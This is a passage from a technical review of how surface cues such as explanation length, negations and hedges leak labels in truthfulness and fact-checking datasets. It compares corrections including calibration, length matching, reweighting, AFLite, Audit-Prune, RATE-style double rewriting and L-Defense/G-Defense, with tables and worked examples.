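| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
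|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

*Correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt, and how often a judge favored the corrected model's choice over the uncorrected one's, adjusted for length. From Lamparth and colleagues.*

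Differences between prompts would explain why calibration overcorrected. If requests for essays received long, high-scoring responses and simple questions received short, low-scoring ones, the curve would include the whole difference as length bias, and subtracting it would penalize the longer of two essays too heavily. The opposite could happen in mathematics, where hard problems may have long, low-scoring solutions. On a set of school mathematics problems, calibration did leave all five models favoring longer solutions, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy in choosing solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

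Removing the correlation between score and length didn't guarantee better choices. With the length direction removed, AllenAI-Llama-8B had almost no such correlation, but its win rate of 46.2% was the lowest in the table. The correction must have removed something useful or left a more serious problem uncorrected.

The comparison of the two corrections isn't neutral, because Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers and were testing their own method against a competitor's. They also used only one standard setting of calibration for all the models, as its developers had done. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and AlpacaEval's adjustment for length is itself imperfect. The re-test is more convincing as evidence that a pooled correlation can hide a bias than as a ranking of the methods.

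Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none had enough evidence that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the re-test. Another twelve reported better results from the trained language model but didn't adequately track other features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the model's responses. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting responses were.

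The survey applies a demanding standard that didn't exist when most of these works appeared. A correction that falls short of it may still have worked, and some of the twelve may well have improved their models with no serious side effects. But a low correlation with length, the usual evidence of success, is not enough to show that a correction worked.

### Preference is not truth

A preference, unlike a truth label, can favor a false response. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. They also cite a training run that made responses about one point more complete on a seven-point scale but less factually correct. Removing length bias from a reward model may help it predict what people would choose on reflection, but those choices still aren't truth labels.

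Preference data tend to favor longer responses, but the longer answer in HaluEval's question-answering data is usually the false one. If a developer reused a reward model to detect hallucinations in that data, its bias toward length could lead it to score the hallucinations higher than the true answers.

In preference data, some of the bonus for length is deserved, because a detailed answer may be more helpful. In one study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, two common corrections, the two-output design and balancing the training pairs by length, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which raters favored the longer response. Removing length information from fact-checkers' explanations should do less harm, as long as the evidence in them stays intact.

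The proof about fixed test sets also applies less directly to a veracity model that only labels claims. Nobody is training a language model to score well on it, so correcting it doesn't change the texts it will receive. It can still fail on new texts with different cues, but a test on those texts would reveal this. The proof applies much more directly when developers use an answer verifier or hallucination detector as a reward. If the detector still scores confident wording higher after they correct its length bias, training will produce confident wording whether or not the answers are true.

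## Does rebalancing the data remove the leak or move it?

Rebalancing means dropping, resampling or reweighting examples until a surface feature no longer predicts the label. It doesn't change the texts themselves, so nobody has to check whether an edit changed the facts. The simplest version for explanation length is *length matching*, in which a developer sorts the explanations into length ranges and keeps equal numbers for true and false claims in each range.

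An invented dataset of 300 true claims and 300 false ones shows how this can go wrong. Half of the claims in each group are simple and half are complex. Among the true claims, all of the simple ones and half of the complex ones have short explanations, and the rest have long ones. Among the false claims, all of the complex ones and half of the simple ones have long explanations, and the rest have short ones. A rule that calls a claim true when its explanation is short is right 75% of the time. A rule that uses only complexity is right 50% of the time, because each label has as many simple claims as complex ones.

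Suppose a developer balances length across the labels by keeping 75 short and 75 long explanations per label, chosen at random. Length now predicts the label no better than guessing. But all the remaining long explanations of true claims are for complex claims, and all the remaining short explanations of false claims are for simple ones. Predicting that complex claims are true and simple ones false is now right 67% of the time.

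| Claim and explanation | Original: true | Original: false | Matched on length: true | Matched on length: false | Matched within complexity: true | Matched within complexity: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, short | 150 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Simple, long | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex, short | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex, long | 75 | 150 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 75 |

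*Number of claims of each kind. The figures for random matching are averages.*

Claim complexity already leaked the label before length matching. Among claims with short explanations, 100% of the complex ones were true, compared with 67% of the simple ones. Among claims with long explanations, 33% of the complex ones were true, compared with 0% of the simple ones. But complex claims also tended to have long explanations, and claims with long explanations were more often false, so the two tendencies cancelled out until length matching removed the link between length and truth.

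Matching on length separately within each level of complexity solves this problem without discarding any more examples. It keeps 150 claims per label, and length and complexity do not predict the label, separately or together. However, it leaves only short explanations of simple claims and long explanations of complex ones. A model trained on these data gets no long explanations of simple claims, and a test set built the same way would not show how it handles them.

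The developer also has to know that complexity matters, and can rarely match answers on everything that might matter. Dividing each of the six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues use into three levels would produce 729 combinations for TruthfulQA's 1,580 answers, or about two answers per combination. Many answers would have no counterpart with the other label.

### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count more in training. In the invented dataset, a developer could weight each example by 1/*P*(label | length), which is 1.33 for the common combinations, such as a true claim with a short explanation, and 4 for the rare ones. Length would then no longer predict the label, but guessing from complexity would again be correct 67% of the time. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 600 weighted claims are equivalent to about 450 equally weighted ones,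 compared with the 300 that remain after matching. Reweighting therefore wastes less data than matching, but it also moves the leak to complexity.

Schuster and colleagues used reweighting to neutralize the giveaway phrases in FEVER's claims. They gave each training example *i* an extra weight α_i and defined the bias of phrase *j* toward label *c* as the weighted share of claims containing the phrase that have that label:

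*b*_j^c = Σ (1 + α_i) [over claims with phrase *j* and label *c*] / Σ (1 + α_i) [over all claims with phrase *j*]

They then chose the weights that minimize

Σ_j max_c *b*_j^c + λ‖α‖

The first term is small when no phrase favors any label, and the second discourages large weights. In training, they multiplied each example's loss by 1 + α_i.

Reweighting the data to flatten a strong cue puts a lot of weight on a few examples. Lowering the share of "did not" claims that are refuted from 83% to a third would require giving each claim in the other 17% about ten times the weight of a refuted one. Any labeling errors among those claims would also count about ten times as much.

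The weights flattened the cues, lowering the share for "did not" to 35% and leaving the other nine leading phrases between 30% and 35%. BERT's accuracy on the newly written pairs, where the old cues no longer help, rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%. Its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. An older model, ESIM, gained 3.4 points on the new pairs and lost 4.8 on FEVER. Either individual phrases were a small part of the problem, or the new pairs were hard for other reasons, such as conflicts with facts BERT had learned in pretraining.

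Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization Ability*, did not list phrases at all. They trained BERT on hypotheses alone to estimate *P*(*y* | *h*), the probability of the correct label given the hypothesis, and weighted each example by its inverse. Small errors in the estimate can matter a great deal, since changing it from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the weight from 100 to 50. They therefore added a smoothing term ε:

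*w* = 1 / [(1 − ε) *P*(*y* | *h*) + ε]

With ε = 0.1, the same change moves the weight only from 9.2 to 8.5. The table shows results for models trained on SNLI. SICK and JOCI are inference datasets in which people labeled ready-made pairs, so the habits of SNLI's writers should matter less there.

| Smoothing ε | AUC from the hypothesis alone | SNLI | SNLI, hard examples | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
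| No weights | 0.850 | 87.0% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 83.6% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.532 | 78.9% | 75.4% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.478 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| 0 | 0.478 | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.6% | 44.2% |

*Leakage on SNLI, and accuracy of a model given both sentences, from Zhang and colleagues.*

With little or no smoothing, the AUC fell below 0.5, so the hypothesis-only classifier had learned the reverse of the original cue. The effect was stronger on MultiNLI, where the AUC went as low as 0.417. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to imperfect estimates of *P*(*y* | *h*). A developer who aims for the lowest possible AUC could therefore replace the original leak with a reversed one.

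The model given both sentences did best on the hard examples and the outside datasets at ε = 0.1, which left most of the leak in place. The same setting also gave the best results on SICK and JOCI after training on MultiNLI, although no setting improved accuracy on MultiNLI's own hard examples. Removing part of a leak may therefore work better than removing all of it, because heavier weights make training noisier. The gains were small except on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, where MultiNLI's cues had been misleading and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.8%.

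This method should not use explanations in place of hypotheses. A good explanation should predict the label, so the method would give the most weight to explanations that seem to support the wrong verdict, many of which would be confused or mislabeled. It is safer to estimate the label's probability from length or other surface features alone.

### Filtering out whatever is predictable

Adversarial filtering removes the examples that a classifier predicts most reliably, without naming any cue in advance. *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense puzzles, introduced a relatively cheap version called AFLite. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tested it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

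1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, then use it to compute a numerical representation of every remaining example. Discard the part used for fine-tuning.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were correct.
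4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

AFLite cut SNLI from about 550,000 pairs to 182,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 62% when it was trained and tested on the filtered data. Le Bras and colleagues found that models trained on the filtered data did better on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat common shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1% on pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. On two harder kinds of pair, it rose from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave lower scores than the full data on all three, so the improvement must come from which examples AFLite kept.

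Results on more ordinary tests were mixed. Across seven categories of logical, linguistic and stress tests, filtering raised accuracy in four and lowered it in three, never by more than three points. On questions that need world knowledge, a random subset gave higher accuracy (56.4%) than the filtered data (53.9%).

The 30-point fall on SNLI doesn't measure how much SNLI leaked, because AFLite removes examples whose labels are easy to predict from either meaning or cues. The representations it used came from a model that read both sentences, so they carry both kinds of information. If AFLite were applied to explanations, it could discard the clearest evidence along with the longest texts.

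### Audit-Prune, step by step

Namjoo and colleagues designed Audit-Prune to remove only the leakage that their six surface features can detect. It works on pairs, each with a true and a false answer, and begins by training a logistic regression to tell the two apart. For pair *i* and feature *f*, let Δ_i,f be the true answer's value minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. Let Δ̄_f be the average gap across the dataset, and β_f the weight the classifier gives the feature. The pair's score is

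*b*_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δ_i,f|, summed only over features for which Δ_i,f and Δ̄_f have the same sign

A high score means the pair strongly reinforces the dataset's overall pattern. For example, suppose true answers generally have more negations and more words, with weights of 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for words. A pair whose true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher in negations and 0.5 higher in words scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the true answer instead has fewer negations than the false one, only the difference in words counts, and the pair scores 0.05.

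The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, recalculates every score and repeats. It stops when the cross-validated AUC reaches a chosen target, here 0.53. It then restores any removed pair that would not push the AUC above the target.

On TruthfulQA, Audit-Prune first removed 403 of the 790 pairs, then restored 89, leaving a subset called TruthfulQA-476. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528. Recalculating the scores was necessary to get that low, because a version that ranked all the pairs once and removed them in that order never got below 0.583. Namjoo and colleagues also adapted AFLite to TruthfulQA, and at the same size it left an AUC of 0.603. The comparison favors Audit-Prune because it prunes using the same measure on which the two methods are compared. AFLite targets patterns found in neural representations, so a test based on such representations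 could favor it instead.

The low AUC also means less than it would in a new dataset, because the algorithm selected pairs that the audit does poorly on. Namjoo and colleagues warn that a larger set of features could catch more leakage but also make it easier to overfit in this way.

To test whether pruning changed the benchmark's results, they ranked 14 open-weight models by accuracy on the full and pruned versions. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For 50 random subsets of the same size as the pruned version (476 pairs), the average correlation with the full version was 0.961, and 8% had a correlation below 0.915. Pruning therefore changed the rankings slightly more than the average random subset did, but not by an unusual amount.

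High rank agreement is not clearly a good sign here. If some models benefited from the leak more than others, removing it should change their ranking. Other researchers selected another subset of about 100 pairs to reproduce models' scores on the full benchmark, and it still had an AUC of 0.702, so a subset can preserve results without removing the leak.

### A test of misconceptions with fewer denials

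The word "no" appears in 195 of TruthfulQA's true answers and 49 of its false ones. Audit-Prune lowers the AUC mainly by removing pairs in which only the true answer denies something, but a truthful model should often deny a false belief.

Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad. All 37 categories keep at least one pair, and the share that survives is similar for the questions TruthfulQA's developers wrote to trip up models (56%) and for the rest (65%). By subject, however, the shares vary from 10% to 100%:

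| Category | Pairs before | Pairs after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Nutrition | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Superstitions | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Myths and fairytales | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| Paranormal | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| Health | 55 | 31 | 56% |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| Confusion between people | 23 | 19 | 83% |
| Misquotations | 16 | 14 | 88% |

*Selected categories in TruthfulQA-476, from Namjoo and colleagues.*

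Superstitions, myths, fiction and the paranormal together made up 12.5% of the original benchmark but only 6.9% of the pruned one. These subjects lend themselves to questions like "What will happen if you break a mirror?", where the true answer is that nothing will happen.

Rebalancing can change scores even for a model that ignores style. Suppose a model is right on 40% of the pairs that require a denial and 80% of the others. If denials fell from a third of the pairs to a tenth, the same model's score would rise from 67% to 76%. Rank correlations might not show this shift if it affected most models equally.

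The original mix is also biased, because a model that favored any answer containing "no" would do well on TruthfulQA. A developer could correct this by adding questions instead of removing them, especially questions about misconceptions that are themselves denials, such as the belief that organic farming uses no pesticides. A truthful model would then have to say "yes" about as often as "no", and the test would still cover superstitions.

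### A filter that lowered one cue and not the other

In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) combined filtering with rewriting. They used GPT-5.2 to write premises and hypotheses about Southeast Asian culture, allowing the hypotheses for each premise to differ in length by at most four words. They then tried to predict the label of every pair with two classifiers, a logistic regression on word counts and an NLI model based on DeBERTa-v3. Since neither classifier should have learned much about the region, they treated a correct prediction as a sign of a shortcut and had GPT-5.2 rewrite the pair.

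Only 492 of the 23,712 pairs (2%) passed the first round, and the researchers stopped after four rounds. A "normal" subset of 1,443 pairs comes from the first round, and a "hard" subset of 717 consists of rewritten pairs. The researchers tested both subsets for leaks with two simple rules. One labels the longest hypotheses as entailed, the middle ones as contradictions and the shortest as neutral. The other does the same with the number of words the hypothesis shares with the premise.

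| Rule | Unfiltered | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis length | 51.0 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| Word overlap | 57.0 | 54.1 | 39.7 |

*F1 scores (%) on the English text, from Chomphooyod and colleagues.*

In the hard subset, word overlap became much less useful, but length predicted the label slightly better than in the unfiltered data. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the rise to an excess of entailed pairs in this subset. They may be right, since this F1 score depends on how common each label is, so a three-point difference can't show that the leak grew. Still, two filters and a rule about length failed to remove the cue. This also isn't a pure test of filtering, because the hard pairs are new text rather than old pairs that passed the filters.

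The researchers also prompted two language models with only the hypotheses, and their F1 scores were between 21% and 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing. These scores are weaker evidence of clean data than they seem, because the models had not trained on SEA-NLI and so had no chance to learn cues specific to it.

Keeping only the examples a fixed classifier gets wrong can create a leak. With two labels, anyone could predict every label by reversing the classifier's answers. With three labels, as in SEA-NLI, each wrong answer rules out one label, which raises the accuracy of guessing from 33% to 50%. AFLite and Audit-Prune reduce this risk by retraining their classifiers as they remove examples.

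Combining the subsets could add another leak. Accepted texts grew longer with each round of rewriting, and the later rounds produced the subset with too many entailed pairs. In the combined data, longer texts would therefore be entailed more often, even if length did not predict the label within either subset.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied a similar leak in chest X-rays, where the source is a hospital rather than a website or a round of rewriting. They trained models to detect diseases using images from one or two hospitals. They then divided patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and judged each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding a second hospital lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, apparently because the disease was more common at one hospital and the model predicted it partly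 from signs of where the image was taken.

The researchers then discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. The balanced mixture was better than the unbalanced one in 45 of the 47 cases, but better than data from a single hospital in only 33. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had not done harm, probably because it discarded useful data.

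Compton and colleagues also point to a theoretical reason why balancing can fail. Even if the label and the source are unrelated overall, they can be related among inputs that look alike. Suppose some fact-checkers are always blunt, while others are blunt only about false claims, and both check equal numbers of true and false claims. Bluntness is then evidence of a false claim in the second group but not in the first. A model would therefore benefit from guessing the author, and it could go wrong on new authors. According to the theory, this problem arises when the source can't be fully determined from the input. Length can always be measured from the text, so the problem is more relevant to balancing authors or websites than to length matching.

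### How much should a developer balance?

Researchers disagree about which correlations a developer should try to remove. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest view in *Competency Problems* (2021), arguing that in tasks meant to test language understanding, no single word should predict the label, because a word's meaning depends on context. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not conclude from this word alone that a review is positive. For two labels, their standard requires *P*(*y* | word) = 0.5 for every word.

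They model the habits of dataset writers as selective rejection. Starting from balanced data, a writer who comes up with an example that combines a given word with the "wrong" label discards it with probability *r* and tries again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the favored label is then

*P*(*y* | word) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the share is 67%. Collecting more data does not reduce this share, but it does make smaller biases detectable. If *r* is 0.1, the share is only 52.6%, but after about 8,900 occurrences the bias would be statistically significant even in a test that corrects for checking 28,000 different words.

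In SNLI, that test flags ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which lean slightly toward neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean toward entailment. These small biases seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. Words with strong statistical evidence of bias raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 points compared with words without it. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

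In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply that balancing single words is not enough. They give the example of a training set with four reviews, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can memorize the four word pairs and will then misjudge "not very good", because it contains "very good". Complexity is a similar cue in the original version of the invented dataset. It doesn't help predict the label on its own, but it does among claims whose explanations are equally long.

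Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can remove everything there is to learn. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. If a developer also balanced the pairs, each combination would appear equally often with both labels, and no model could learn the rule. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious cues and keep enough of the signal.

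They doubt that developers should look for it. When context is missing, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A perfectly balanced dataset would teach a model nothing about these defaults. They also describe an arms race in which stronger filters lead to stronger models that solve the filtered data, as on HellaSWAG, where the first baseline scored 47% and later models reached 93%. They recommend training on richer contexts such as negation and sarcasm, letting models abstain when unsure, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

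The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they have different aims. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a model understands language, and they accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious cues and can help models generalize. Their impossibility argument is about removing every correlation, which a developer with one known leak doesn't need to do.

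The objection that balancing destroys knowledge also applies to some features much more than others. The length of a fact-checker's explanation gives a veracity model no facts it needs about the world, so balancing length loses little besides data. But the word "no" is often part of the truth in an answer about a superstition, so balancing it can remove useful knowledge. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite concurrent work by Jacob Eisenstein, who concluded that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject.

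## Does rewriting the explanations remove the leak or move it?

Rewriting lets a developer adjust the length or tone of each explanation directly while keeping every claim, including the myths and superstitions that pruning tends to remove. But a language model usually does the rewriting, and it can leave traces of its own style or change the facts.

The rewriting model's style can also leak the label, depending on which explanations it rewrites. If it rewrites only the explanations of true claims, its style marks a claim as true. If it rewrites every explanation with the same instruction, its style appears under both labels, although it may still rewrite explanations of true and false claims differently. A developer can also discard the original explanations and have the model write two new ones for each claim, one arguing that it is true and one that it is false.

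### Rewriting only the true explanations

Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the real-news explanations in their Hindi dataset because many of them never stated that the news was true. They left the fake-news explanations as the fact-checkers had written them. Their prompt required the model to use only information from the article, keep its order, and insert at least two statements that the news was true.

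In the published example, the original text reports an election rally held by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The rewrite opens with "This news is completely true" and later adds "This information is also true." It ends with the argument that the report appears to be genuine because it contains no emotional language or misleading elements. These additions total about 40 words in English translation, and most of the other sentences barely change.

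The ending breaks the rule against adding content, and its argument from style is a shortcut. Bansal and colleagues criticize the same kind of reasoning in the machine-written explanations they use as bad examples, one of which calls a news item fake partly because its tone is "formal and professional". The rewriting step therefore added a shortcut to an explanation that was supposed to be a good example.

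Rewriting the explanations probably also created a leak. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 5,000 real-news explanations and none of the 5,000 fake-news ones, so a classifier that recognized the model's additions could separate the two groups without checking any facts. This is an inference from the procedure, since Bansal and colleagues did not test for such a leak or report lengths by verdict. If most rewrites resemble the published example, deleting the added sentences might remove much of the leak.

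The leak should not have inflated their own results for detecting fake news, where the best model reached 81.2% accuracy. Their models receive only the opening paragraph of each news item, which GPT-4o-mini did not rewrite, and then produce a verdict and an explanation. The leak is a risk for developers who reuse the explanations as input to a veracity model.

The rewriting may still have affected how the models learned to write. Training made the preferred explanations more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For fake news, a person wrote the preferred text and language models wrote the three rejected ones, so a model could learn to favor human prose. For real news, a language model had rewritten the preferred text and also produced one of the rejected ones. The difference between human and machine prose therefore separated preferred from rejected text much more clearly for fake news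 than for real news.

### Machine style can suggest truth or falsehood

A model trained on the Hindi explanations might learn to associate machine-written prose with truth, but some misinformation detectors have the opposite bias. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Su and colleagues, who found that detectors flagged machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news. The detectors also misclassified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. The second result is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because paraphrasing real news should not make it false.

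Rewriting can also make false news look real to a detector. In another 2023 study cited by Lai, Wu, Guo and Hooi had language models rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, which lowered the F1 scores of leading detectors by up to 38%. So a developer can't assume that machine prose will always push a detector toward the same label. The effect depends on the style the model imitates and on which label had more machine-written text in the detector's training data.

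### Rewriting every text twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to cancel some of the side effects of rewriting when measuring how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a response, such as length. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses can mislead, because the long ones may also be better written. Having a language model shorten each long response gives a closer comparison, but the model may also correct typos or improve the grammar.

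One solution is to rewrite each response twice with GPT-4o and compare the two rewrites. If the original is long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the short version. Both rewrites have passed through GPT-4o, so if it always corrects typos, neither has any.

Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite of *y* in which the attribute is present (*w* = 1) or absent (*w* = 0). For a response that originally has the attribute, the estimated effect is

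δ = *R*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 0))

For a response that originally lacks it, the estimate is

δ = *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

RATE averages δ over all the responses.

Reber and colleagues tested the method with an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that start with one. When they asked GPT-4o to change the opening, it also corrected the typos. The table shows the reward model's scores for two of the reviews.

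| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, has no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

*Scores for two film reviews, from Reber and colleagues.*

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives effects of −2.0 and 0, or −1.0 on average. RATE compares each first rewrite with its second rewrite and gives effects of 0 and −0.1, or −0.05 on average. Over the full dataset, the first two methods became more biased as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

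A second experiment measured how much a film review's length affects a sentiment classifier's output, an effect that should be close to zero. The researchers selected reviews to make the correlation between length and positive sentiment progressively stronger. As it strengthened, the simple comparison's estimate grew, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate didn't change.

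Simple comparisons found a much larger effect of length than RATE did for several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. But at least some length bias is real, since the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to steps that merely repeated themselves. The RATE estimates also suggest that one reward model designed to correct length bias improved less than it seemed to and may have started penalizing complexity.

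A developer could use RATE on a veracity model by shortening and lengthening its explanations and comparing the scores. This would show whether the model relies on length, but it wouldn't repair the training data. To repair the data, the developer could apply the same principle and train only on text that has passed through the same rewriter.

### When the side effects don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. First, side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. Second, side effects must change the score by an amount that does not depend on the attribute, so a typo must lower the score by the same amount in a long response as in a short one.

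The first assumption can easily fail when the attribute is truth. Suppose a developer has a language model turn true explanations into false ones and back again, to see whether a reward model prefers the truth. If the rewriter adds a hedge to 40% of the false versions and 10% of the true ones, and each hedge lowers the score by 2 points, the resulting error is

2 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.6 points

RATE would estimate that truth raises the score by 0.6 points even if truth had no effect on the reward model's score. More rounds of rewriting would not help, because the rewriter would add hedges at the same unequal rates each time.

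Rewriting can also add a new leak to training data if the rewriter treats true and false claims differently, even when the instruction is the same for both. Suppose a developer asks for a neutral version of every explanation, and the rewriter hedges 40% of those for false claims and 10% of those for true ones. Even if no original contained a hedge, a rule that labels claims with hedged explanations false and the rest true would be right 65% of the time on balanced data.

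A rewriter may also correct false text. When rephrasing the statement that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it might call this a common myth or say that the wall is not visible from there. The new text would be true but still carry the label *false*. This is a greater risk for datasets of true and false answers than for fact-checkers' explanations, since a good explanation of why a claim is false is itself true.

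If the second assumption fails, RATE's estimate may apply only to rewritten text. For instance, if typos lower the score more in long responses, length will affect the score differently in messy originals than in GPT-4o's cleaned-up versions. A veracity model that will judge ordinary posts therefore also needs testing on ordinary posts.

Comparing the second rewrite with the original can reveal side effects, because both have the same value of the attribute. Reber and colleagues did this after changing the sentiment of responses and changing it back, and found that the reward model's scores had shifted. A developer of truthfulness data should run this check separately for true and false texts. Similar score shifts in both would be reassuring, though there could still be side effects that don't change the scores.

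### An explanation for each verdict

L-Defense, the system described in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, uses a language model to generate a case for "true" and a case for "false" for every claim, then gives both to a smaller classifier. In three published examples, the case for "false" relies on a lack of evidence, although one claim is false, one is half true and one is true. The phrase "no evidence" is therefore a much weaker clue than it would be if it appeared only with false claims.

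L-Defense's prompt limits each explanation to fewer than 200 words, but this doesn't make the two sides equally long. Suppose the explanation for the correct verdict averages 20 words more than the other, and the two lengths are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 30 words. Choosing the longer explanation would be right 68% of the time, even if both were always under the limit.

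The paper doesn't give separate explanation lengths for the two sides, so its measurements don't show whether such a gap exists. When ChatGPT writes the explanations, they average 267 tokens on RAWFC, a dataset of claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, and 226 on LIAR-RAW. These averages are for the final explanations the system presents, including pairs it joins when it predicts "half true".

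It does compare their quality, using ratings by ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Correct label | Informativeness, "false" side | Informativeness, "true" side | Soundness, "false" side | Soundness, "true" side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Half true | 3.98 | 4.28 | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| True | 3.85 | 4.46 | 3.92 | 4.45 |

*Quality of explanations on RAWFC, from* Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model.

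The system depends on this gap because its developers assume that the explanation for the correct verdict will usually be better. As with Kumar and colleagues' justifications, the gap could come from better information or just from a more confident tone. ChatGPT may also have given higher ratings to explanations it agreed with.

The "true" side is more informative than the "false" side by 0.61 points for true claims, and it is also more informative for half-true claims. For false claims, the "false" side leads by only 0.11 points. A classifier that chose the more informative text would therefore lean toward "true".

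Removing the retrieved evidence from the prompt lowered the Llama 2 version's macro-F1 from 60.1% to 52.5%, still well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. But another language model scored 53.8% after fine-tuning on the claims alone, so this result doesn't establish that the explanations leak through style.

L-Defense's developers later built G-Defense, which splits each claim into smaller claims and writes two explanations for each. It bases both explanations on the same five retrieved sentences, whereas L-Defense selects different evidence for each side. Sharing the evidence removes one reason for the two texts to differ. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average macro-F1 of 64.3% on RAWFC for G-Defense, compared with 61.2% for the best version of L-Defense.

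The G-Defense prompt specifies short explanations that don't state the label, but it sets no word limit. Some of the published examples still begin with phrases like "The claim is false because". Each smaller claim has an explanation for each verdict, so these phrases show which verdict the writer had to argue for, not which one is correct.

More seriously, the writer sometimes won't argue for the wrong side. One of the smaller claims is that the 22nd Amendment, which limits how often a person can be elected US president, was meant to prevent Franklin D. Roosevelt's re-election. The explanation that should support this claim contradicts it, as does the opposing explanation. A classifier could learn that when the two explanations agree, their conclusion is correct.

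Wang and colleagues count weak arguments for the wrong verdict as an advantage because they help the classifier. That is reasonable when the model writing the explanations has accurate information about the claim. If that model has learned a false rumor as fact, though, both explanations might support the rumor, and the classifier would have learned to rely on their agreement. Testing the system on events after the writing model's training cutoff would show how much it depends on what that model had learned.

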